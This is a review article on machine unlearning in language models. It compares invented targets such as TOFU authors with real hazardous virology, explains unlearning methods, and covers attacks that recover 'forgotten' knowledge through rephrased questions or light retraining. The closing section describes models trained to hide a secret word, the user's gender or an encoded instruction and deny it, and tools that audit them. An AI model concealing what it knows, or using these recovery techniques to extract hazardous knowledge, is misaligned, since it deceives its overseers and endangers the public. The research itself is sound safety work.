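# Arbitrary and meaningful targets in tests of machine unlearning and suppression

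## What is being compared, and what counts as forgetting?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen information or ability and keeps everything else. The idea is older than today's large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from very large collections of text. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, trace it to privacy rules, which created a need to remove the influence of particular training examples from models already in use. Retraining without those examples would work, but it is far too expensive for a model with billions of parameters. Researchers therefore look for cheaper ways to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that hold whatever it has learned. Safety has since become another motive. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous questions, but users can often persuade it to answer anyway.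 If the knowledge were gone, the model could not reveal it even when persuaded to answer.

Anyone who proposes such a procedure has to show that it works, and the tests come in two very different kinds.

Deeb and Roger (2024) tested unlearning on invented facts in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They generated random names and gave each a random birth year, such as 1965 for Aidan Li. They trained a language model on these pairs, ran an unlearning procedure on sentences stating them, and then asked the model multiple-choice questions. A model that has forgotten should pick 1965 for Aidan Li no more often than 1958, 1961 or 1994.

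Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, did not need to teach their models the material to be forgotten, because the models had already learned a good deal of virology from their ordinary training text. Experts wrote multiple-choice questions on the areas of biology that could help someone build a weapon, and the unlearning procedure ran on research papers from those areas. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy on the questions falls towards the 25% expected from guessing while the model still answers questions about ordinary biology and other subjects. Li and colleagues divide the knowledge into three levels. The model should keep general biology but lose expert-level virology. The questions leave out the highest level, actual weapons instructions, which Li and colleagues expect a model to be unable to use once it has lost the expert-level knowledge.

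The birth years are an *arbitrary target* because researchers invented them and trained them into the model to study their removal. The virology is a *meaningful target* because it exists in the world and someone has a reason to remove it. In either case, the material to lose is the *forget set* and the material to keep is the *retain set*. Deeb and Roger used general exam questions as the retain set for the birth years, and Li and colleagues used text from Wikipedia. The model, the target and the measurements together make up a *testbed*.

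### Removal and suppression

It is not obvious that the two tests ask for the same thing. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the word "unlearning" for deleting a precisely specified set of training data. Write $D$ for all the training data and $F$ for the forget set. The unlearned model $\Theta'$ should then be nearly indistinguishable from a model $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ that somebody trained from scratch on everything except $F$:

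$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the distribution of models that training could produce (training involves chance, so the same data can give slightly different models), $\mathrm{Dist}$ is the chosen distance measure, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. The birth-year test fits this definition well because $F$ is a list of sentences that the researchers wrote. The virology test does not, because it starts from a subject rather than a list of documents. Someone has to decide where dangerous virology ends and useful virology begins, which Yoon and colleagues regard as a matter of policy. They illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still state that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Most of the field still uses "unlearning" for both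 tasks.

A model can stop giving an answer in two ways. *Removal* means the information is no longer in the weights. *Suppression* means it is still there but the model does not normally show it. Ordinary questions cannot distinguish the two, but the difference matters when someone tries harder to extract the information, for example with unusual prompts or further training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks outcomes by how well they withstand such attempts. Pure suppression of outputs holds only against people who can do no more than prompt the model under standard conditions, and weakening the model's internal representations ranks next. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) makes a similar distinction inside the network. The decoder, which turns internal states into words, affects how much an observer can learn from the outputs, and this can be close to nothing. But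 the information that survives in the internal states depends on the backbone underneath, whatever the decoder does.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, suggest that data-protection law may require unlearning to achieve removal, whereas suppression may be enough for filtering harmful content.

Deeb and Roger define a fact as removed when nobody could work out from a model's weights which version of the fact it was trained on. For example, the World Health Organization (WHO) was founded in 1948. Suppose a second model is trained on text from a world identical to ours except that the WHO was founded in 1949. Before unlearning, the two models' weights differ systematically because each has stored its own year. After genuine removal, the weights might still differ because of randomness in training, but not in any way that depends on the year.

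In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, treated as a random variable, let $\theta$ be the weights after training (which depend on $Y$), and let $U$ be the unlearning procedure. Removal is complete if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another: $I(U(\theta); Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid U(\theta))$, with $H$ for uncertainty. If 1948 and 1949 were equally likely beforehand, $H(Y)$ is one bit, and the criterion requires that someone who has studied every one of the unlearned weights still faces that full bit of doubt. This is a strong demand. A model computes its outputs from its weights and the prompt, so if the weights carry nothing about the answer, no prompt can bring it out. The reverse does not hold, since a model might decline every question about the WHO with 1948 intact in its weights.

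As Deeb and Roger note, one limit of the criterion is that it applies only to questions whose answers nobody could practically guess from other knowledge. For example, anyone with a rough idea of what the WHO is knows that it is not a million years old, and no unlearning procedure should have to erase that knowledge.

The criterion and the retraining definition can also give different results. Many documents state the WHO's founding year, so a model retrained without one of them will still know it. Yoon and colleagues accept this as correct unlearning, because the model learned the answer from data it was allowed to use. By Deeb and Roger's standard, nothing has been removed. The two standards give the same result for an invented birth year that appears only in the forget set, so researchers have to choose between them only when the target is meaningful.

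No one can compute the mutual information directly for a real fact either, because that would take a second pretraining run on altered text. Deeb and Roger estimate it with a *retraining test*. They randomly split the facts that unlearning was meant to remove into two groups, where knowing one group doesn't help a model guess the other, and train the unlearned model on one group only. If accuracy on the other group recovers, those facts must still have been in the weights. If it stays near chance, they are probably gone, though a better attack might find them.

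### Three families of method

Ordinary training lowers a loss, which for a language model is high when the model gives low probability to the words that actually come next. *Gradient ascent* instead adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set, on the theory that this roughly undoes the training that put the material in. It minimises the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the forget set, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. In the birth-year test, it makes "1965" less and less likely after Aidan Li's name.

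Left alone, the procedure has no reason to spare anything else, so *gradient difference* adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\text{Loss} = -\,\text{Loss}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}$$

When the retain coefficient $\alpha$ is 0, the method is plain gradient ascent. A larger $\alpha$ protects the retain set more and usually weakens forgetting.

There is a flaw in the forget term. It has no floor: the logarithm of a probability can fall without end, so the procedure goes on pushing at an answer the model has already stopped giving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, blame this for what they call catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general abilities fall apart during unlearning. Their remedy, *negative preference optimization* (NPO), borrows from a method that trains models on pairs of answers, one preferred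 and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half and puts the forget set in it. With $\pi_0$ for the model as it stood before unlearning, the loss is the average over the forget set of

$$\frac{2}{\beta} \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

(Zhang and colleagues call $\pi_0$ the reference model. In unlearning the same phrase often means something else, a comparable model that never learned the target, and that is the sense worth keeping.)

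The formula is easier to understand through its gradient, which is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight:

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_0^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two probabilities are equal and $W$ is 1, so NPO makes the same update as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, $W$ drops to about 0.18 when the probability of the answer falls to a tenth of its original value, and to about 0.02 when it falls to a hundredth. NPO therefore gives each example less weight as the model stops producing it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this reduction disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Researchers often add a retain term to NPO too.

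*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced for hazardous knowledge, works on a different part of the model. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer hands the next a long vector of numbers, its hidden representation of the text. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) draws the contrast plainly: NPO operates on the outputs and RMU on these hidden representations. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, write its loss as

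$$\mathbb{E}_{x_F}\big\| h_\theta(x_F) - c\,u \big\|^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_R}\big\| h_\theta(x_R) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x_R) \big\|^2$$

where $h$ is the representation at one chosen layer, $x_F$ and $x_R$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, $u$ is a random vector of length one that stays fixed throughout, and $c$ sets how far out the representations should go. The left-hand term drags the representation of every forget text towards the same meaningless point. The right-hand term holds the representation of every retain text where a frozen copy of the original model has it. On forget texts the later layers then have little to work with, and Dang and colleagues argue that the model loses confidence in its next word and answers wrongly or with nonsense.

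Gradient ascent and NPO require an answer $y$ to make unlikely. The RMU loss doesn't include an answer, so RMU requires only samples of the kind of text to scramble. This suits a subject like virology, where nobody can list every fact that should be removed.

Researchers disagree about which of these methods count as attempts to remove knowledge. Ren and colleagues, who sort methods by purpose, class gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as removal-intended because they are meant to undo training, and RMU as suppression-intended. Yoon and colleagues sort by what a method can guarantee. They put gradient ascent and NPO under suppression, because lowering the probability of certain outputs does not guarantee a match with a retrained model, and they call RMU obfuscation. Neither classification establishes whether a particular fact, such as Aidan Li's birth year, is still in the weights.

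### What the contrast bundles together

A randomly generated birth year and expert knowledge of virology differ in several ways besides how dangerous they are. If a method behaves differently on the two, any of these differences could be responsible.

The plainest difference is that one target is invented and the other real. A model usually learns invented facts in fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, and real ones in pretraining, the main run on a large body of text. *PreUnlearn* (2026) calls the two set-ups "fine-tuning-then-unlearning" and "direct unlearning". But real material can also enter in fine-tuning. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for models that handle images as well as text. Five use synthetic targets that the model learns in fine-tuning, while another, OFFSIDE, fine-tunes real-world facts into the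 model. The text benchmark MUSE is similar. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) describes its task as removing books and news articles from a fine-tuned model.

*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite combination, invented facts that the model encountered in training much closer to pretraining than to a quick fine-tune. It mixed texts about synthetic people, with details such as email addresses and phone numbers, into billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary pretraining text.

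Targets also differ in how *connected* they are to other knowledge. Nothing follows from Aidan Li's birth year, and no other birth year in the set helps anyone guess it. Expert virology, by contrast, rests on general biology and shares much of its vocabulary. Chew and colleagues expect synthetic fine-tuned facts to be relatively isolated, and pretrained knowledge to be deeply entangled with other things the model should keep. Connection is a property of the subject matter that anyone who knows the subject can see, while *entanglement* is the degree to which changing a model's knowledge of the target also changes what it should keep. Connection may well lead to entanglement, but only experiments can show whether it does. Real facts can also be fairly isolated. Another of Deeb and Roger's forget sets holds the years of twentieth-century events, such as the release of Pac-Man in 1980. Models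 know these dates from pretraining, but knowing one is almost no help in guessing another.

Targets also differ in size. The birth-year test targets a list of facts, and the unlearning procedure uses every one of them. Li and colleagues try to remove a whole domain of knowledge, and they withhold the test questions from the procedure, so it has to generalise from a sample of papers to knowledge that the sample may not contain. A related problem is whether the forget set matches what the model has learned. *Confess What You Know* (2026) points out that synthetic benchmarks ensure this match by design, because the forget set is a portion of what the researchers have just taught the model. With real people or real science, researchers have to assemble a forget set from outside sources and hope that it covers what the model has learned.

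| Target | Invented or real | Learned in | Connections | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth years, Deeb and Roger | Invented | Fine-tuning | Almost none | Listed facts |
| Personal details, Boglioni and colleagues | Invented | Continued pretraining | Within each person's profile | Listed facts |
| Books and news in MUSE | Real | Fine-tuning | Those of ordinary prose | Listed documents |
| Years of events, Deeb and Roger | Real | Pretraining | Few | Listed facts |
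| Virology, Li and colleagues | Real | Pretraining | Many | A domain |

All five rows concern *knowledge*, but some targets are *behaviour*. A backdoor is a habit that someone plants in a model, such as giving a wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers plant backdoors to make model organisms, which are models with a known odd property to study. Yoon and colleagues stress that the training examples behind a backdoor are there to produce the habit, not to be memorised. The right measurement is therefore how often the trigger still works, rather than how well the model remembers the examples. The same problem can arise without a backdoor. If a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, the developer may later have to make the model unlearn them. If the model then refuses those problems but keeps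 all the skill it gained from them, it has forgotten very little.

### Why use invented targets at all?

Nobody has a practical need to make a model forget Aidan Li, but invented targets are attractive partly because they are safe. Researchers can publish the whole forget set, attack the unlearned model freely, and release whatever they recover. Li and colleagues could not do this with virology, because a public collection of dangerous questions would help an attacker. Instead, they wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous knowledge, so even this meaningful test measures a stand-in for what people are worried about. Two additional experts judged whether each biology and chemistry question was too sensitive to release, and the team checked the whole set against United States export rules.

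Known ground truth is probably the larger attraction. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses invented authors because the fine-tuning data is then the exact and only source of the facts, and because researchers can control how much of it the model sees. They can't be sure of the source or the amount of exposure with pretrained knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues also control *where* the facts go. They let only a preselected 5% of the eligible weights change while the model trains on a given group of synthetic people, so they know which weights an unlearning method should alter. *Behemoth* (2026) uses fully synthetic data, down to the grammar of the sentences, and describes this as giving up realism for precise measurement.

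Arbitrary targets also cost less to create. The questions for the virology test and its companions in cybersecurity and chemistry cost more than $200,000 to develop, while a random generator can produce birth years at almost no cost. The saving is even greater when researchers want to judge unlearning against a model that never learned the target. They can make that model by repeating the fine-tuning without the fact if it was added there, but they would have to repeat the pretraining if the fact came from pretraining.

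## What do tests on invented facts show?

Researchers who test unlearning on invented facts usually use TOFU, which Maini and colleagues built around fictitious authors. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it the de facto testbed for language models, and researchers still test new methods on it. For example, Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) used it in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* to test a method for handling deletion requests that arrive one after another.

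### How TOFU produces a score

Maini and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few fixed attributes for each of 200 invented authors, such as a birthplace, a birth year, a genre and the parents' occupations, and asked for 20 questions and answers about each author. They fixed the attributes because an early trial without them had produced many authors born around 1975 and many book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on all 4,000 pairs. This raised the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.36 to 0.98 on ROUGE, a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1.

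The unlearning method then receives the questions about 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (the 1%, 5% and 10% splits) and has to remove what the model learned about those authors while keeping the rest. Maini and colleagues also train a reference model by fine-tuning the original Llama on the remaining authors only.

A good unlearned model should behave like the reference model. Comparing their answers word for word wouldn't settle this, because a model can lose a memorised phrase and still favour the right fact. The *truth ratio* instead compares a reworded correct answer with five false ones:

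$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} P(\hat a_i \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $\tilde a$ the reworded correct answer, the $\hat a_i$ the false answers, and $|a|$ the number of tokens in an answer. The exponents turn the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers don't score lower just because they have more tokens.

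The correct version gives the primary genre of Carmen Montenegro, one of the authors, as historical fiction, and a false one gives it as romance. Suppose the fine-tuned model assigns the correct version a probability of 0.60 per token and the five false versions 0.20, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05. The false ones average 0.12, so the truth ratio is 0.2. After unlearning, the correct version might drop to 0.30 while the false ones average 0.27, which makes the ratio 0.9.

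A model that was never trained on facts about Montenegro may still assign romance a higher probability than historical fiction, or the reverse, so unlearning should not aim for a ratio of exactly 1. Maini and colleagues therefore use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the unlearned model's ratios with those of the reference model. On the 1% split, each model produces 40 ratios, one per question. The test statistic $D$ is the largest difference, across all cut-offs, between the share of one model's ratios below the cut-off and the share of the other's. If 30 of the unlearned model's ratios lie below 0.5 but only 18 of the reference model's do, and no other cut-off gives a bigger difference, then $D = 12/40 = 0.30$.

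*Forget quality* is the p-value of this test: how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When both models answer $n$ questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give comes to roughly

$$p \approx 2e^{-nD^2}$$

with a ceiling of 1. The example scores about 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A gap of 0.20 would score 0.40, and a gap of 0.40 would score 0.003.

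At least on the smallest split, a model can score high while still knowing some of the answers. A model that matches the reference model on 35 questions and still knows the other five answers perfectly would have a forget quality of about 0.92 or higher, because five questions out of 40 can create a gap of at most 0.125. The test also becomes stricter as the number of questions grows. A gap of 0.20 gives a score of 0.40 on 40 questions but about 0.0000002 on 400.

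A model that produces random words can also score well on forget quality. Maini and colleagues point out that such a model may give similar, very low probabilities to true and false answers, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the reference model. They therefore report forget quality alongside *model utility*, which combines three measurements on each of three sets of questions about the fictitious authors the model should remember, real authors, and general facts about the world. Model utility is the harmonic mean of these nine numbers, so one very bad result is enough to pull the score down.

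The four simple methods in the original paper did poorly. On the 1% split, none got Llama-2-7B above a forget quality of 0.01. On the larger splits, some scored well but with a severe loss of utility, and one unlearned model ended an answer about an author's career with "running running running". When gradient difference removed ten authors, performance dropped sharply on the other fictitious authors, dropped less on real ones, and stayed nearly unchanged on general facts. So even invented facts are not fully isolated from a model's other knowledge, or at least from knowledge of the same kind.

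Scores improved quickly. Five months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% split.

### High scores under persistent questioning

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, tested whether such scores hold up under less cooperative questioning. The team was from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, and Microsoft Research described the work in the blog post *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all of TOFU and then applied six methods to the model.

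Four of the methods change the weights: NPO, RMU, SimNPO (a simplified NPO that omits the comparison with the original model), and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two change the prompt instead. ICUL puts worked examples before each question, including a wrong answer to the question that the model should no longer be able to answer. SPUL learns a short numerical prefix that steers the model away from the forget set.

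| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Leakage under altered questioning, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | Not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | Not tested |

Gupta and colleagues concluded that the two prompt-based methods break down as the forget set grows, and left them out of the harder test for that reason. But applying the forget quality formula in reverse to ICUL's scores gives a largest gap from the reference model of about 0.20 on 40 questions, 0.125 on 200 and 0.12 on 400. The gap doesn't grow (though part of it on 40 questions is probably chance), which suggests that the score collapses because the test gets stricter with more questions. For the same reason, AltPO's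 0.994 on 400 questions is much more impressive than SimNPO's 0.999 on 40.

For the harder test, a separate model rewrote each of the 40 questions about two authors the tested model was meant to forget in eight styles, and revised the attempts that failed. A judge model then scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a leak. With each of the four unlearning methods, the leak rate was only 3 to 15 percentage points lower than before unlearning. Multiple-choice versions had the lowest leak rates, between 45% and 70% depending on the method, while some other styles reached 90% or more.

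The judge's scores do not show that three quarters of the facts survived, because the judge made errors. One member of the team checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the judge on seven. In two of the other three, the judge counted a made-up wrong answer as a leak. For instance, a SimNPO model changed an author's parents from a florist and a game developer to an architect and a journalist, and this answer scored 0.739. In the third, a correct disclosure scored 0.190, just below the threshold.

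Some TOFU answers are also easy to guess. The paper's main example of recovery is a SimNPO model stating that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model that had never seen TOFU might well say. Deeb and Roger's random birth years avoid this problem, because a name gives no hint of the year. Gupta and colleagues don't report the most useful number for comparison, which is the reference model's leakage rate under the same questioning. If that rate were 60% because of guesses and judging errors, NPO would have eliminated more than half of the leakage that unlearning could eliminate, but if it were 10%, NPO would have achieved very little.

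Even so, some of the leaks are clearly real. An NPO model reproduced word for word a long sentence about how one author's parents had shaped the author's writing, and an AltPO model named the correct French literary prize for another. Nobody could guess either from the author's name. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) provides separate evidence for SimNPO, from a test that altered how the model was questioned on the 40 questions of the 1% split. When the conversation already contained some genuine material from the forget set, the SimNPO model's overlap with the correct answers was 0.544, against 0.529 for the original model. That material gives some help, but both models had it.

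The leaks also differ between methods. Across 320 question-style pairs, the correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was at most 0.29. The low correlations suggest that each method suppresses the knowledge differently and misses different parts of it. If the leakage came from a few facts that are hard to suppress, the methods would probably fail on the same questions. However, noise in the judge's scores would also lower the correlations.

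Gupta and colleagues also translated the plain questions into seven languages, and only about 3% of responses in those languages passed a threshold for overlap with the correct answer. This low rate is hard to interpret because they don't report one for the original model, which may not have answered well in those languages either.

### Why forgotten answers come back

An attacker who can train the model further has more options than one who can only ask questions. Several teams have found that a little extra training on harmless text can bring forgotten answers back, even when the text doesn't contain them. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that this depends more on the text sharing sentence form with the forgotten material than on sharing its topic, which was the usual explanation.

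The researchers used the 5% split of TOFU and looked at questions that ask for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and a birth date. After unlearning, they trained the model further on one of two sets. One contained other questions about the same authors, for example about their awards. The other contained full-name questions in the same form about authors whose details the model was supposed to retain. They measured similarity of form by dividing the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another by the length of the longer text, then subtracting the result from 1. The full-name questions about other authors scored 0.45 on average, and the questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

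In one set of runs, 23 steps of training on the same-form questions brought back 80% of the forgotten names, while training on the same authors brought back none, even after 47 steps. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO and a third unlearning method. Yoon, Hong and colleagues also gave the reference model the same extra training, a control that the study of altered questioning lacks, and it never produced any of the forgotten names. The extra training therefore cannot have taught the model the answers, which must have been in the weights all along.

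An answer such as "The full name of the author is..." has a template, which many answers share, and a keyword, the name. Yoon, Hong and colleagues tracked the model's loss on each part and found that unlearning suppressed the template much more than the name. When they supplied the opening words of the answer, the model completed it with the forgotten name about 90% of the time. So the model had mostly lost the ability to begin the sentence. Training on other authors' names restored that ability, and the model then produced the forgotten names again.

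TOFU itself seems to create much of this effect, since its questions are unusually uniform. When Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many different ways before unlearning, the model lost the template and the name together. Supplying the opening words then recovered 30% of the names early in unlearning and none later. After 50 steps of unlearning, the same-form questions no longer recovered anything. Rephrasing also reduced side effects, raising average performance on the authors the model should keep from 0.16 to 0.31.

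They also looked for the effect in knowledge from pretraining, but the results were less clear. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn Harry Potter trivia and then trained it on quiz questions about other fictional worlds. This training restored much of the lost knowledge, while a passage about Harry Potter that contained the answers to half of the test questions restored little. But they had picked ten Harry Potter questions because they were similar in form, so this target was templated too.

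Another experiment used ordinary prose from a review article on enzymes that help regulate blood pressure. Yoon, Hong and colleagues kept some of its sentences but replaced the key terms with irrelevant words, so that a "zinc ion" became a "baroque ion". Training on these sentences restored nearly all of the lost performance on five test questions, which shows that the effect doesn't need question-and-answer templates. However, five questions are very few, and the altered sentences still named the main enzyme, so they shared some of the topic as well as the form.

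Another result fits neither explanation well. Yoon, Hong and colleagues repeated an earlier benchmark's experiments with the same number of training steps for every text, and most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter. They attribute this to the filler being as similar in form to the forgotten material as the other texts were. But the similarity scores are all around 0.18, far below the 0.45 of the matched TOFU questions, and meaningless Latin hardly seems to share the form of English trivia. A simpler possibility is that some unlearning is so shallow that almost any further training disturbs it. Sentence form would then determine how fast the answers return on uniform data like TOFU, and would matter less elsewhere.

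### False facts about real people

TOFU's invented writers have no true biographies for a model to fall back on, so after successful unlearning the model should simply not know the answers. *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2024) planted false facts about 50 real people, such as a wrong birthplace for Nelson Mandela in the paper's illustration, and tested whether unlearning could bring back what the model had known before. The planted facts are arbitrary, but the model already has pretrained knowledge about these people. The original model, before the false facts were planted, serves as the reference, so there is no need to train a separate one.

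Rezaei and colleagues collected 1,051 true facts from Wikidata, a public database, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 short passages containing false versions of them, so that each false fact appeared about 60 times. They varied how many true facts about unrelated subjects the passages also contained. In the 2024 results, the clean model answered 65.8% of the questions correctly. Training on passages with only false facts reduced this to 61.5%, while training on passages with the largest number of unrelated facts reduced it to 44.5%. The researchers had not expected the extra material to make the corruption worse, and suggest that models learn more effectively from longer and more varied passages.

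They then ran three unlearning methods on the most heavily corrupted of these models. NPO brought accuracy back to 63.9%, nearly the original level. Gradient ascent lowered it further, to 38.0%, and a variant that also keeps the model's predictions on other text steady left accuracy at 44.7%. The probabilities the models gave to different answers help explain these results. Both NPO and gradient ascent made the false answers less likely, so both would pass a test that only checks whether the model has forgotten them. But gradient ascent spread the probability over other plausible answers, while NPO returned it to the true ones.

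None of the methods had access to the true facts, so the knowledge that NPO recovered must have stayed in the weights throughout the corruption while the false facts suppressed it. The planted facts therefore acted much like the unlearning methods in TOFU, which also left knowledge in place.

This success is limited in two ways. First, Rezaei and colleagues made the corruption and the unlearning act through the same kind of small add-on to the model's weights, which makes the corruption easier to reverse. Knowledge from pretraining is spread over the full set of weights, so unlearning it lacks this advantage. Second, the methods recovered little accuracy after a messier kind of corruption. For this test, they replaced the people in passages from Wikipedia articles with five of their targets, so that the model read a wider variety of wrong things about each than it did in passages written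 around a list of false facts. Accuracy on those five people fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and no method brought it above 32.4%. NPO, which had restored nearly everything when the corruption came from listed false facts, reached 31.2%.

### What a failure proves and a success leaves open

TOFU makes unlearning easy, because the forget set is exact and complete. Maini and colleagues had in mind a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, whom they expected to be easier to forget than a celebrity. If a method leaves facts recoverable even under these conditions, there is little reason to trust it to remove knowledge of virology.

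Not every failure on invented facts carries over to real ones. The fine-tuning in TOFU shows the model each answer five times, at the very end of its training, until it can recite most of them. Few private people are covered that heavily in pretraining data, so in this respect TOFU may be harder than the situation it imitates. A failure that goes away when researchers rephrase the questions in the forget set, as it did for Yoon, Hong and colleagues, was also partly caused by the data.

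A success is harder to interpret because it depends on how the researchers tested the model. Many tests use the model's most probable next word at every step, whereas deployed chatbots usually pick each word at random in proportion to its probability. *Leak@k*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that almost all existing methods fail when answers are sampled this way, both on TOFU and on two benchmarks with real material. If an unlearned model gives the right answer 5% of the time, a test that checks only its most probable answer will miss it, but someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

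TOFU also doesn't require a method to generalise, as the virology test does. Its test questions come from the forget set given to the unlearning method, with the answers reworded, so a method can get a perfect score by removing only what the forget set states.

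## What do secret words and planted backdoors show?

When an unlearned model stops naming an invented author's birthplace, researchers have to work out whether it no longer contains the fact or just doesn't output it. In other studies, researchers train models to hide information, so they know it is there, and then test which tools can find it.

### A word the model must never say

In the party game Taboo, one player describes a word without saying it and the others guess. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, to be the describer. Each copy had a different common noun, such as "smile", as its secret word. Another model wrote the training conversations, in which the assistant gives hints and the user either guesses wrong or asks for another hint.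 The secret word never appears in these conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. Because the assistant denies every guess during training, the finished model also denies correct ones.

A Taboo model is designed to suppress its secret word. It couldn't give sensible hints without representing the word in some form, so the information must be in the weights. If a tool can't find the word, it has missed something that is there, so its failure to find anything in an unlearned model would be weak evidence of removal.

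Cywiński and colleagues compared black-box techniques, which use only a model's input and output text, with white-box techniques, which use its internal state. They tried two white-box tools. The *logit lens* converts the hidden representation at a middle layer into next-word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separately trained network that breaks the representation into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. These features often correspond to recognisable concepts.

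| Technique | Attempts that found the word | Models whose word came up at least once in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 2.4% | 17.5% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, before any play | 2% | 15% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, after three turns of play | 57.5% | 70% |
| A second model guessing from the hints | 54.5% | 95% |
| Logit lens, best candidate | 16.5% | 35% |
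| Sparse autoencoder, best candidate | 12% | 35% |
| Logit lens, five candidates | 35% | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five candidates | 35% | 55% |

The two most successful techniques depend on the game of Taboo. Supplying the start of an answer rarely worked until the model had already given a few hints, and the second model simply played the game well. Cywiński and colleagues give that last result little weight because they doubt it would carry over to a model concealing an objective. The five-candidate figures also come from a lenient test, since ten attempts with five candidates each can name up to 50 different words.

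Later in 2025, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues added two other kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained Gemma on 500 questions that people might ask about their own health or lifestyle, with answers that always suited a woman (or, in another copy, always a man). The model learned to fit its answers to that gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. They also trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much bigger model, to follow an encoded instruction that came with each request, such as to reply in Polish, without disclosing it. A smaller model acted as the auditor. It was given the type of secret and had to guess the secret itself from one exchange and whatever a given technique had revealed.

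When the exchange consisted of a direct question and a refusal, the best techniques were again those that started the model's answer for it or had it write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy seemed to have less effect. With their help, the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time on both the gender and the hidden instruction. The two figures aren't equally impressive, because random guessing gets the gender right half the time, while the score for the instruction comes from the best of five guesses, which another model judged for similarity to the true instruction. The white-box tools also helped, though less. As a check, the researchers gave the auditor the same internal information from the original models. It helped only a little, and only with the encoded instruction, which the original Llama could already partly decode.

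On Taboo, none of the techniques did well against direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues think this is specific to the set-up, because the fine-tuning strongly suppresses one English token. The black-box techniques did notably better when they also asked for the word in another language. The block was therefore very narrow, rather like the one in TOFU, where unlearning had mostly stopped models from producing the opening words of an answer.

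The white-box tools had a different problem. A model can refuse a direct question without retrieving its secret, so on many attempts its internal state held no trace of the secret for the tools to read. The same could happen when someone inspects an unlearned model this way. If the tools find nothing, the fact may be gone, or the question may just not have led the model to retrieve it.

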